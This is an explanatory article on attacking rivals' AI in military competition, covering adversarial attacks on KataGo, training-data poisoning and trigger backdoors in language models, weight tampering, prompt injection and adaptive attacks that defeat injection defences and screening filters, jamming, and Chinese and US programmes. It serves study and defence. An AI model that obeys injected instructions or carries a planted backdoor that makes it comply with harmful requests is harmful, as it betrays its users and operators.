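# Countermeasures and the AI race: competing to defeat a rival's AI instead of matching it

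## What does it mean to compete by defeating a rival's AI instead of matching it?

A number of military and intelligence writers hold that a state behind in AI can jam, deceive, corrupt or disable its rival's AI, while protecting its own, instead of building something as good. Some of these writers think this contest matters more than the race to build the best model. Most accounts of an AI race between states assume that the leader is the state with the most capable systems.

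The board game Go offers a simple example of the difference. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, played far better than any human. Beating it by matching it would have required training a stronger Go player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained a program against a frozen copy of KataGo to find positions that KataGo misjudges. Although this program loses to amateurs, it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and its training took less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. It usually won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat that KataGo didn't detect until too late.

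Amateurs beat the attacking program, the attacking program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. No single ranking fits those three results, so it is hard to say who is "ahead". The experiment's conditions favored the attacker, because Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position they liked and KataGo didn't change while they worked. An attacker in wartime would seldom have either advantage. However, the attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the team had not trained against, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

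### The terms of the argument

Two states have capability parity when their AI systems are about equally capable. The distance from parity is the usual measure of who is ahead, and analysts often express it in months. In 2026, according to The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, the Chinese company DeepSeek acknowledged that open Chinese models trailed the best American ones by roughly three to six months, while the research group Epoch AI put the gap closer to seven months.

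Effective capability is what a system achieves in use against an opponent trying to defeat it. KataGo's effective capability was close to zero against one unusual opponent and overwhelming against all others, and no test of its ordinary play would have revealed this.

A countermeasure is any step that reduces what an opponent's system achieves. A U.S. Army field manual on counterintelligence gives the aim of countermeasures as "the impairment of the operational effectiveness of enemy activity". Under that wording, a side doesn't need an equal system, or even one of the same kind, to use a countermeasure. A counter-countermeasure is a change that restores a system's performance against a known countermeasure. The word comes from electronic warfare, the contest over radio signals, including those used for communications, navigation and radar. The Association of Old Crows' *EW Glossary of Terms*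 (2026) gives as one example a radar that switches frequency to escape jamming, which is noise that would otherwise drown out its signal.

Go also shows how attacks and defences follow each other. After the 2022 result, KataGo's developer began training the program on examples of the ring attack, and it learned to beat the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then retrained that attacker against a defended version. Its win rate rose from zero to 92 percent, using 8 percent of the computing that had gone into the defence. They also tried nine alternating rounds of attack and defence. A new attacker still won 81 percent of its games using under 5 percent of the defender's computing, although it did worse when KataGo had more time to search ahead. Switching to a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either. The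 defences stopped the attacks they were built for and made new ones harder when KataGo searched further ahead. But neither the defences nor superhuman skill made the program robust, meaning able to keep working when inputs are unusual or hostile.

Knowing what a trained model is helps show what there is to attack outside a board game. An ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote, while a trained model computes its output using a very large set of numbers called weights. Engineers run the model on examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time, until the outputs are mostly right. After that, the weights usually stay fixed. The model takes a new input, such as an image or a sentence, and returns a label, a score or more text, and a person or another machine acts on the result.

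An AI model is useful in a war only if its training data and the live data from cameras and other sensors are sound, and nobody has tampered with its weights. It also needs chips and electricity to run, and links to carry information to it and answers back. The people who receive its output have to trust it enough to use it, but not more than it deserves. Counter-AI means operations against any of these when they belong to an opponent. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists similar targets: an adversary can steal or hack model weights, poison training data, blind or spoof sensors (spoofing is sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real), disable data relays, or damage the hardware.

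Cutting communication links is the clearest example. Most military AI works only with an internet connection, according to The Cipher Brief, and OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides access to its models only through the cloud. An enemy who cuts the connection makes such a model unusable, even though its test scores haven't changed. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that most of its future operations will have poor connectivity or none.

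### The parity view

The US Department of War (2026) has issued the most emphatic official statement of the view that capability comes first. In the department's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a memorandum of 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". He orders officials to arrange with vendors for the newest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. He also sets up seven projects with monthly progress reports and directs investment to areas where the United States is already strong: computing, model innovation, capital markets and two decades of operational data. He considers moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", where alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the objectives its developers and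 users intend.

Hegseth uses the heading "AI Model Parity" to mean that the armed forces should keep level with the commercial frontier at home. The heading can mislead, because he wants to stay ahead of China rather than match it.

There is a reasonable case for matching a rival's AI rather than concentrating on defeating it. A better general-purpose model improves planning, intelligence analysis, programming and logistics together, while a countermeasure often works against only one system or family of systems. A state that breaks its rival's AI removes an advantage but gains none of those abilities, just as the program that beat KataGo remained a bad Go player. Capable AI is also useful for finding flaws in other people's software, so the leader in capability may well lead in countermeasures too. If that holds generally, states should build AI to match their rivals' even if countermeasures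 turn out to matter a great deal.

Its adherents do not ignore attack altogether. One of Hegseth's seven projects, Swarm Forge, is for finding new ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities". In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump again calls for the most advanced models "without delay", but he also requires agencies to ensure that no adversary or commercial supplier can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. This requirement makes the defensive half of the countermeasure contest official policy. On the offensive half, the public text goes no further than an instruction to the intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI, from the hardware up. Both documents have classified annexes, so the public wording is a poor guide to how much the United States is spending on counter-AI.

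### "The wrong race"

The fullest statement of the opposing view is *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026), which appeared in September 2026 in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. Robert Grossman directs a data science centre at the University of Chicago, and Emily Goldman is a cyber strategist at the National Security Agency. They write that militaries are racing to deploy AI, "but that is the wrong race", and that the right one is for what they call analytic superiority. A force has analytic superiority when it can collect and process data, build models from the data and use the models in military systems, while degrading or denying the adversary's ability to do the same. A force can therefore gain it by getting better or by making its opponent worse.

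The main example is the drone war in Ukraine, where Russia's countermeasure was to jam the radio link between Ukrainian operators and their drones. In 2024 Ukraine reportedly responded with a counter-countermeasure called pixel-lock. The operator marks the target on the video picture while the drone is still outside jamming range. A small vision model on board then scores patches of each later frame by how likely they are to be the target, and the drone steers towards the best match without the radio. In 2025 Russia regained the advantage by controlling its drones through fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. Neither pixel-lock nor the cable required a frontier model, and the cable did not use AI at all.

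Grossman and Goldman conclude from this and other cases that a military needs a "good enough" model in the right system rather than the latest model, and that a working model in the field is worth more than a better one still in the laboratory. They criticize Hegseth's memorandum because it is a plan for having the most powerful model, with no strategy for gaining an advantage over a particular adversary. They also say an enemy can attack every part of the process that turns data into military effect: the data, the computing infrastructure, the model and the operation that uses the model. Suppose Blue and Red both use AI to write intelligence assessments. Blue builds a more powerful model with a new kind of data. Red poisons the data that Blue relies on and plants exploits in Blue's computers, to set off when fighting starts.

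Much of this argument is about adoption and would hold even if nobody ever attacked anyone's AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, made the same argument to The Cipher Brief without mentioning countermeasures. He said that once models are good enough, the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster and ties them into real operations. Hegseth could agree, since his 30-day rule is meant to get models out of the laboratory. It is harder to compare a good-enough model with a better one when both are in the field, and Grossman and Goldman are less sure about that. They close with a thought experiment in which Blue gives its commanders and logisticians frontier models while Red links up small models on mobile phones, and they leave the reader to decide who would win. Only a few paragraphs of the article are about attacking the other side's models.

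*Dominating the Digital Space* (Moore and Goldstein, 2025) gives attack more weight. Charlie Moore, a retired US Air Force general, and Brett Goldstein, both at Vanderbilt University, describe analytic superiority as a "dual-action construct": while the United States uses AI to see and act faster, it must also disrupt, manipulate and confuse its adversaries' sensors, AI models and decision systems. They also want heavy American investment in AI, and see countermeasures as a complement to capability.

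Jennifer Ewbank, who led digital transformation at the CIA, makes the largest claim, writing in a 2025 essay for The Cipher Brief that the race to protect AI from manipulation "may be the most consequential AI competition of all". The counter-AI she describes is mostly protective and includes building security into models from the start, testing them with attackers' own techniques and sharing intelligence about threats. She argues that defenders have to cover every flaw because an attacker needs only one, and that a lead in AI is only as valuable as it is resistant to sabotage. In her view, the first country to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, would gain an enormous advantage only if the system could withstand attack, and a vulnerable system might be worse than none.

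### Three claims that tend to run together

These writers defend different claims about countermeasures. The complement claim is that countermeasures matter as well as capability. The substitution claim is that they can stand in for capability, so that a state with weaker AI can make up the difference by attacking the stronger side's AI. The decisiveness claim is that they settle who wins, whatever the gap in capability. Evidence for the complement claim, the most modest of the three, is often cited in support of the other two.

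The complement claim requires only that opponents sometimes reduce the performance of fielded AI enough to matter. It would be weakened if attacks that work in the laboratory failed in the field, or if defenders could undo them immediately and cheaply. The evidence is already good for jamming and severed links, since Ukraine would not otherwise have needed pixel-lock. It is thin for attacks on the model itself, which is why DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called *SABER* to build a team that tests American battlefield AI by attacking it. According to DARPA, researchers have mostly tried such attacks under far cleaner conditions than a battlefield offers and have not demonstrated them in operational settings, so the risks "remain largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told DARPA that nobody has fully explored how an adversary might combine different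 attacks to do real harm. Until someone does, neither a general relying on AI nor a planner hoping to disable an enemy's can be confident of how well such attacks would work.

Substitution has stricter requirements. The weaker side must be able to offset a stronger system for less than it would cost to build an equal one, and the effect has to last long enough to use. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, proposes something close to this for a middle power. It sets aside catching up in the AI arms race and considers where and how Australia should fight. The Go results show that a stronger system can, in principle, be beaten with a small fraction of the defender's computing, and beaten again after each repair. But the attackers had a copy of the target to practise on. If a useful attack on a military system takes similar access, or AI about as good as the target, then countermeasures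 are mainly a weapon for states already near the front, and substitution fails for the states that need it most. It also fails if the rival can counter the countermeasures within days.

Showing that countermeasures are decisive would take a series of conflicts in which the side that won the countermeasure contest also won the conflict, even when its rival had the more capable AI. A capability gap too wide for any countermeasure to offset would refute the claim. So would an advantage that changed hands too often for either side to win by it. The drone war in Ukraine, with one reversal in 2024 and another in 2025, looks more like this second case than like a decisive win. Ewbank is therefore right to say only that countermeasures "may" be decisive. She gives good reasons to think that insecure AI is dangerous to its owner, but no case in which attacks on AI decided a conflict.

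## How can an AI system be deceived, poisoned, jammed or disabled?

An attack on an AI system can target its training data, trained model, live inputs, communication links or computing power. These attacks differ in how much access they require and how long the damage lasts, and these differences largely determine which attacks a state could use in a war.

### Training data

A model learns whatever patterns its training data contain, including any that an opponent put there. Developers of large language models collect text from the public web, where anyone can publish, and there is far too much of it for people to check. Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the trained model is weaker or behaves wrongly. The aim is often a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat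 Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) describes a 2017 example in which an image model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the sign had a yellow square on it. Ordinary tests tend to miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that a poisoner had to control some fixed share of the training data. That would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and generally gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training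 set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

A hundred poisoned documents did not create the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. An earlier experiment had let the attacker control 0.1 percent, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German, and in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In the fine-tuning tests, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000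 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Surprisingly few documents are enough to produce gibberish, but gibberish is one of the easiest behaviours to plant and to measure. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action in a particular situation, would need more documents. A wartime poisoner would probably want that kind of behaviour or something subtler, such as a slanted judgement about one kind of threat or a change in the model's values. The largest model in the experiment was also far smaller than today's leading ones. The team did not check whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and the German backdoor slowly faded when they continued training on clean text. Besides getting documents into the training data, an attacker has to get the trigger in front of the model at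 the right moment.

Military models often train on private data, so an enemy may not be able to poison them through the public web, but it does control what its own equipment looks like. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell of the US Army's cyber institute, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagine an American model that learns to recognize enemy armoured vehicles from surveillance pictures. The enemy paints a red star on every vehicle it expects the Americans to photograph, and the model learns that armoured vehicles have red stars. When war comes, the enemy sends out vehicles without them. They compare this to Operation Quicksilver, in which the Allies invented an army under General Patton to mislead German analysts before the Normandy landings. The example is hypothetical, and anyone who looked through the pictures might well notice the stars, but the attack requires no access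 to American computers.

Poison can stay in a model until its owner retrains it on clean data, which is slow and expensive for a large model. Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have one advantage because the attacker has to act first. The owner can then inspect the data and the finished model, using methods that may not have existed when the attacker planted the documents. Owners can filter the data, keep records of where it came from and search the trained model for backdoors, though none of these steps guarantees a clean model.

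### The trained model

Nobody can read a trained model's weights and tell what it will do, so a tampered file looks much like a sound one. Researchers have altered the weights of a face-recognition model so that it fails only on particular people. To do this to an opponent's model, an attacker must either break into the computers that store it or supply the file in the first place. Supplying it is easier than it sounds, because many developers start from a model they download. According to Smith and Ingram, researchers found more than 100 malicious models in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The files exploited a common format that can run code when loaded, and researchers were still finding such files a year later.

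Attackers can also exploit compression. Small devices such as drones often can't run a full-size model, so engineers shrink it, usually by storing each weight less precisely. Several academic teams have built models that behave well at full precision but misbehave once compressed, so a buyer who tests only the full version would miss the fault.

An attacker may copy a model instead of changing it. One method is to send the model many inputs, record the outputs and train an imitation on them. Starck and his co-authors suggest that an enemy could do this to a targeting system by sending out different vehicles and watching which ones provoke a response, or could capture a drone with the model on board. Neither method weakens the model, but both give the attacker a copy to practise on, as Wang and colleagues had with KataGo.

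Tampering with a model's weights lasts until the owner notices and reinstalls a clean copy, which takes little time. A digital signature shows whether the file has changed since its publisher signed it, but not whether the publisher's training data were clean. To make copying harder, owners can limit who queries the model and how much detail its answers contain, although rivals can sometimes still observe how a system in the field reacts.

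### Live inputs

Someone with no way to reach the data or the model may still control what the model receives. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misreads it. Where training adjusts the weights to make the model's error small, the attacker leaves them alone and adjusts the input to make the error large:

choose δ to maximize L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, such as a photograph, y is the correct label, f is the model, and L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker adds the change δ, and the limit ε keeps it too small for a person to notice. An attacker with a copy of the weights can calculate whether lightening or darkening each pixel raises the error, then shift every pixel slightly in the direction that does. In a 2013 example, a change of this kind made a model label a picture of a school bus "ostrich".

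A common explanation for why such small changes work is that they add up. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of 100,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If each pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.03. If each pixel changes by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 10. Real networks are more complicated, but they respond to small changes enough like a weighted sum for the attack to succeed.

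Without the weights, an attacker can estimate the right changes by querying the model many times. Either way, the attacker must also control the input, which is much harder outside a computer because nobody on the ground can set individual pixels in an enemy drone's camera. Physical attacks do exist, and a Belfer Center report warns that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could make a self-driving car misread it. But *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study of attacks meant to hide objects from the Pentagon's AI, concluded that many are infeasible to design and deploy. They require too much knowledge of the target, and the means of delivering them are impractical. Older techniques are often more practical and effective.

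Camouflage and decoys are the obvious older techniques. If a model learned to recognize tanks in desert colours, repainting them for woodland might be enough to fool it. A dummy tank works because it resembles a real one, so its builders need only a rough idea of how the model recognizes tanks, and the dummy may also fool a human reviewer. In *Negative, suppression is VOID*, Strom (2021), a US Marine major, gives a further reason to expect more deception, which is that troops can't pin down an autonomous weapon with gunfire because it feels no fear. A decoy stops working once the other side learns to recognize it and, if necessary, retrains its model with pictures of decoys.

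RAND, which published the study by Zhang and colleagues, recommends combining several kinds of sensor as a defence, since paint that misleads a camera may not affect a radar. Shaza Arif, writing in The Forge in December 2025, adds that the channels need to be independent, because corrupted data from one can distort the combined picture. Arif also favours keeping people involved in decisions, but acknowledges that human checks reduce the speed advantage that made AI attractive to commanders.

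### KataGo after the first attack

The attacks on KataGo also came through live inputs, since its opponents could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Before the ring attack, Wang and colleagues found a cruder one that led KataGo to pass too early and lose on points. This attacker won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search, although its training used only 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers stopped it with a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass. They then used the same method against the repaired program and found the ring attack. Searching further ahead gave KataGo only partial protection. It still lost 72 percent of its games when it examined ten million positions per move.

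Tseng and colleagues found further weaknesses in the versions of KataGo retrained to resist rings. One attacker won 91 percent of its games against the December 2023 version by exploiting a different error, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attacker did worse when KataGo searched longer. Another attacker used rings again and won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched deeply.

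Over the nine alternating rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. The attacks still took little computing compared with KataGo's original training.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, has since said in a Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because he and others added many examples by hand. But he considers the weakness "still unsolved" as a research problem. He attributes it to the rules of thumb the network has learned for judging whether a group of stones will survive, which work for ordinary groups but fail for rings. Rings are so rare in training games that these errors do KataGo little harm. The network needs a great many examples to learn an exception that a person can understand after a few, and some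 unusual arrangement will still defeat it.

In the summer of 2026 KataGo moved to a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. AI Sensei, a Go-analysis service, reported in *Transformers are here* that the new network plays better and misreads fewer complicated fights. Those gains are in ordinary play, but KataGo's weakness was to deliberate attacks. An earlier transformer, which Tseng and colleagues built for an experiment, lost 78 percent of its games to a ring attack they had adapted to it.

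### Language models and agents

A language model receives its instructions and its reading material as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this by putting text in a web page, an email or a document, and the model follows it as if the user had written it. The attacker needs only a way to get the text in front of the model, which is not hard when the model's job is to analyse documents that the opponent writes. The danger grows when the model is an agent, which can act through tools such as email or a database. Smith and Ingram cite a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that could have leaked private data through the documents it consulted.

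Designers have published many defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model do something its developer forbids. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks got through, but they had usually tested their defences against fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attack programs that were not adapted to the defence.

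Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers, which adjust to each defence. An adaptive attacker proposes prompts, scores how well each worked, keeps the best and uses them to propose more. The team built three automated versions. One followed the model's gradients, much as in the formula above. Another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks, and the third used a genetic algorithm to create new prompts from successful ones. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

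The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two of the defences try to keep a model on its task by marking the trusted text or by repeating the user's request. Fixed attacks had succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, but the genetic search beat both more than 95 percent of the time. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2 percent to 96 percent. Separate programs that screen text for attacks did little better. Three of the four let through over 90 percent of attacks, and the most resistant let through 71 percent. A defence called MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy request and compares the two runs. It failed 76 percent of the time against an attacker that knew nothing about it, and 95 percent of the time against one that knew how it worked.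 People were better attackers than the automated search, which succeeded 69 percent of the time on a selected set of cases, while the human competitors collectively succeeded on all of them.

We can learn from these results what a determined attacker can eventually do, but much less about how difficult it is. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and when they attacked the screening programs they could see each program's confidence score, which a military system would not report to an enemy. But anyone can practise on a commercial model, and Hegseth's 30-day rule is meant to bring the newest commercial models into military use.

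Later work has found more effective defences. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training an attacking model and a defending model together, so that each keeps adapting to the other. Three established jailbreak methods succeeded 45 to 62 percent of the time against the original model, but only 7 to 25 percent of the time after this training. However, Nasr and colleagues consider established methods too easy a test.

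*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection defences, uses an attacking program that rewrites injected text until it gets past the defence in place. If the defenders train a detector on the rewritten text, the program starts again. The two strongest defences, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where the details of an action may come from instead of trying to recognize malicious text. For instance, an agent might be allowed to send a file only to an address that the user supplied, so an address planted in a web page has no effect. Such an agent can probably do less with what it reads.

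The same back-and-forth appears in robots. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (October 2026), attackers and defenders of a driving system and a humanoid robot revised their methods over eight generations. New attacks defeated earlier defences, the defenders partly recovered, and some failures persisted. In the fifth and sixth generations, the attackers began to target the new defence itself. Each machine had only one run, so the experiment is more an illustration than a measurement.

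### Communication links

Jamming works because a radio receiver picks up whatever reaches its antenna on the right frequency. Distance matters a great deal, because in open air a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the antennas are similar, the ratio of jamming to signal at the receiver is:

J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

P_J and P_S are the power of the jammer and the sender, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the receiver. A jammer one kilometre from a drone can match the signal from an operator ten kilometres away with a hundredth of the power. Satellite-navigation signals are even easier to jam because they travel thousands of kilometres and arrive very faint.

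Jamming requires a transmitter within range, but no knowledge of the AI or access to it. The effect begins at once and ends when the jammer stops or a jammed drone leaves the area. The victim notices immediately, and the transmissions can reveal the jammer's position. Spoofing is harder because the false signal must have the right format and timing, but if it succeeds, the receiver may keep working with false information and raise no alarm. A sender can prevent most spoofing, but not jamming, by adding a code to its signal that only the sender can generate.

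Defenders can respond to jamming by changing frequency, using antennas that favour one direction, or doing without the radio link, as Ukraine did with pixel-lock and Russia did with fibre-optic drones. Moving the model onto the drone can reduce its reliance on the link but creates other risks. Engineers usually have to compress the model to fit the drone's chip, and an enemy who recovers the drone may recover the model too.

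### Computing power

AI runs on specialized chips and on software assembled from many outside packages, and few organizations can inspect all of it. In late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package to a public software library under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a leading tool for building AI models. The standard installer could install the malicious package instead of the genuine one, and the package collected user names and files from the affected computers. It was meant to steal data, but the same method could be used for sabotage.

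Smith and Ingram argue that breaking into the computers around a model is often more practical than calculating adversarial examples. An intruder can slow a model down until its answers arrive too late, or flood its operators with false alarms until they stop trusting it. Such gradual damage may go unnoticed for longer than a shutdown. However, they assume that the attacker can already get into the system, and gaining access to a well-guarded military network takes most of the effort.

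Attackers can also target hardware. Someone with access to a chip's design or manufacture could hide a circuit in it that corrupts or leaks a model. The owner can't remove the circuit with a software update, so it may last as long as the chip. Researchers with physical access to a machine have also extracted a complete model by reading the unencrypted traffic between a graphics chip and the rest of the computer. A strike on a data centre can disable it until the owner rebuilds. Defences include checking the origin of software and chips, encrypting traffic inside the machine, and keeping spare computing capacity at other sites.

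### Comparing the methods

Decoys and jamming need the least access, but they are also among the easiest attacks to notice and adapt to. A state can use both without advanced AI of its own. Tampered weights and hidden circuits can last much longer, but the attacker usually has to put them in place before the fighting starts. Poisoning the public web is an exception because it takes few resources to attempt and may still persist, though the attacker can't be sure which models will learn from the poisoned data or how they will then behave.

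| Method | Access needed | How long it lasts | How easy it is to notice | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A way to publish or alter material that developers will collect | Until retraining on clean data; may fade sooner | Hard if a trigger hides it | Filtering data, recording its origin, searching for backdoors |
| Tampering with weights | Entry to storage, or a place in the supply chain | Until the owner installs a clean copy | Hard by inspection, easy with a valid signature to compare | Digital signatures, testing in isolation, testing the compressed version |
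| Adversarial example | Control of the input, plus a copy of the model or many queries | Until the model or the sensors change | Hard in a digital image, easier on a physical object | Several independent sensors, training on known attacks |
| Decoy or camouflage | A rough idea of what the model looks for | Until the opponent learns to recognize it | Moderate; a closer look often reveals it | Several independent sensors, human review, retraining |
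| Prompt injection | A way to place text where the model will read it | Until someone removes or blocks the text | Often hard, because the text can look routine | Limits on which actions outside text can influence |
| Jamming | A transmitter within range | While the jammer transmits | Immediate | Changing frequency, directional antennas, running the model on board |
| Spoofing | A transmitter within range and knowledge of the signal | Until the receiver detects the false signal | Harder than jamming | Authentication codes, checks against other sensors |
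| Attack on software or chips | Entry to the network, the supply chain or the building | From hours to the life of the chip | Obvious for a shutdown, hard for slow damage or a hidden circuit | Checking suppliers, encryption, spare capacity elsewhere |

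## Which militaries are preparing to attack rival AI, and on what scale?

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has probably published the most explicit ideas of any military about attacking an enemy's AI. The United States has several public programmes, but nearly all aim to protect American systems. Writers in Australia and Taiwan have urged their governments to take up counter-AI. No country seems to publish what it spends on attacking other countries' AI, so outsiders have to judge the scale of the effort from newspaper articles, exercises and purchasing notices.

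### Chinese writings and exercises

The PLA's ideas appear mainly in its official newspaper, PLA Daily. The newspaper's editors check that articles agree with military and party positions, according to *PLA Daily translation*, a post on the forum LessWrong. PLA Daily articles are a good guide to what the PLA is willing to discuss, but they don't show what it has ordered or funded.

Interest in attacking AI goes back several years. PLA Daily (2020) warned that algorithms built on big data are still vulnerable to poisoned data, and that breaking into a potential enemy's systems is normal in war. PLA Daily (2021) predicted that deception with data would spread from people to machines. Its example was the Normandy landings, for which the Allies sent two scout aircraft to Calais for every one they sent to Normandy, and dropped two tons of bombs on Calais for every ton they dropped on Normandy.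 The article advised officers to defend against deception by collecting data from several sources and checking it repeatedly.

A PLA Daily article in May 2025 described how to attack an enemy AI's data, algorithms and computing power, and argued that hitting all three at once is the most reliable approach, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (November 2025). Attacks on data include feeding in junk or corrupted examples, and fitting vehicles with coatings and emitters that imitate another vehicle's radar, heat and even engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to confuse the model or send it on fruitless searches. The article described two kinds of attack on computing power. A "hard kill" is a physical or cyber strike on data centres and links, while a "soft kill" floods the area with electromagnetic noise until the enemy's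 computers are too busy to be useful.

One of the article's more practical proposals is to imitate another vehicle's heat and radar signature, which is an extension of ordinary camouflage. Its proposal to disrupt an AI's "reward" signals, the feedback from which some systems learn, is less practical because it only works on a system that is still learning, and most models have fixed weights by the time they reach the field.

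Defense One's main example of these ideas in practice is an exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert. Blue Force fired on what looked like Red Force's artillery and seemed to destroy it. As Blue began moving its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half its firing units. Red's commander had set out decoy guns and devices that imitated the signatures of real troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting mistook these for real targets, and Blue gave away the positions of its own guns by firing at them.

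The exercise shows that a decoy can expose an attacker as well as waste its ammunition. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Blue's officers might have fired at the same decoys without AI advice. Other training is more modest. In August 2023 a Chinese drone regiment began mixing real and fake targets in its drills so that pilots had to tell them apart. PLA Daily has also urged commanders to practise overruling bad advice from their own machines.

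Chinese writers openly acknowledge that the PLA still has much to do. Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #5*, read seven PLA Daily articles on military data from May 2025. One called for strategies of "anti-AI warfare", arguing that adversaries such as the United States will rely heavily on AI. Others complained of incompatible hardware and software, data that one part of the force can't share with another, and officers who trust their intuition over analysis or rely too much on automated systems.

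### What the PLA has tried to buy

Purchasing notices are a useful check on these articles. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids from Chinese companies that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They translated the requests with a language model, then read a large subset themselves. They concentrated on sensing, targeting, communications, cyber operations and command.

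Most of these requests would help the PLA see more and decide faster. The PLA wanted AI to recognize submarines from sonar, combine satellite pictures with video to follow ships, and predict political unrest from the news. It also asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

Probasco and colleagues describe no request for a tool to poison a rival's training data or create adversarial examples. The closest offensive requests were for AI to detect and interfere with satellite communications, a library of jamming algorithms, and a cyber-defence platform that deceives intruders and traces them to their source. Several other requests were for tools to protect Chinese systems from deception, including software to detect camouflaged soldiers, algorithms to resist jamming, and a deepfake detector with four detection models.

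Counter-AI therefore looks like a small part of what the PLA was openly seeking, but its share can't be calculated. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by type because many cover several tasks or give too little detail. Classified purchases are missing, and the requests end five months before PLA Daily set out its three targets. The selection also leaves out much of what the PLA would use for counter-AI, because an inflatable gun or a camouflage net doesn't count as AI-related. A request doesn't show that anyone delivered a working product. Most requests were for small sums and allowed only three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments.

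Chinese companies sell equipment suited to attacking a rival's AI. Defense One lists full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, camouflage that works against cameras, radar and infrared sensors, and transmitters that create false radar targets. It also names software, sold by Tencent and other firms, that tests AI models by attacking them. The vendors sell this software for defence, but using it also builds skills that are useful for attacking other people's models.

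Public statements differ on how much AI the PLA has in service. Chinascope, which summarizes Chinese media, reports that a January 2026 People's Daily article described AI-driven electronic warfare as moving from experiment into active deployment. Two months later, China for the first time named "intelligentization", its term for bringing AI into the armed forces, as a focus of defence spending. Zhang Junshe, a military expert, told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that this work had only just begun (Guo, 2026, *Defence spending names "intelligentization" for the first time*). Both could be right, because the PLA could field jamming and decoys before the rest of the force modernizes.

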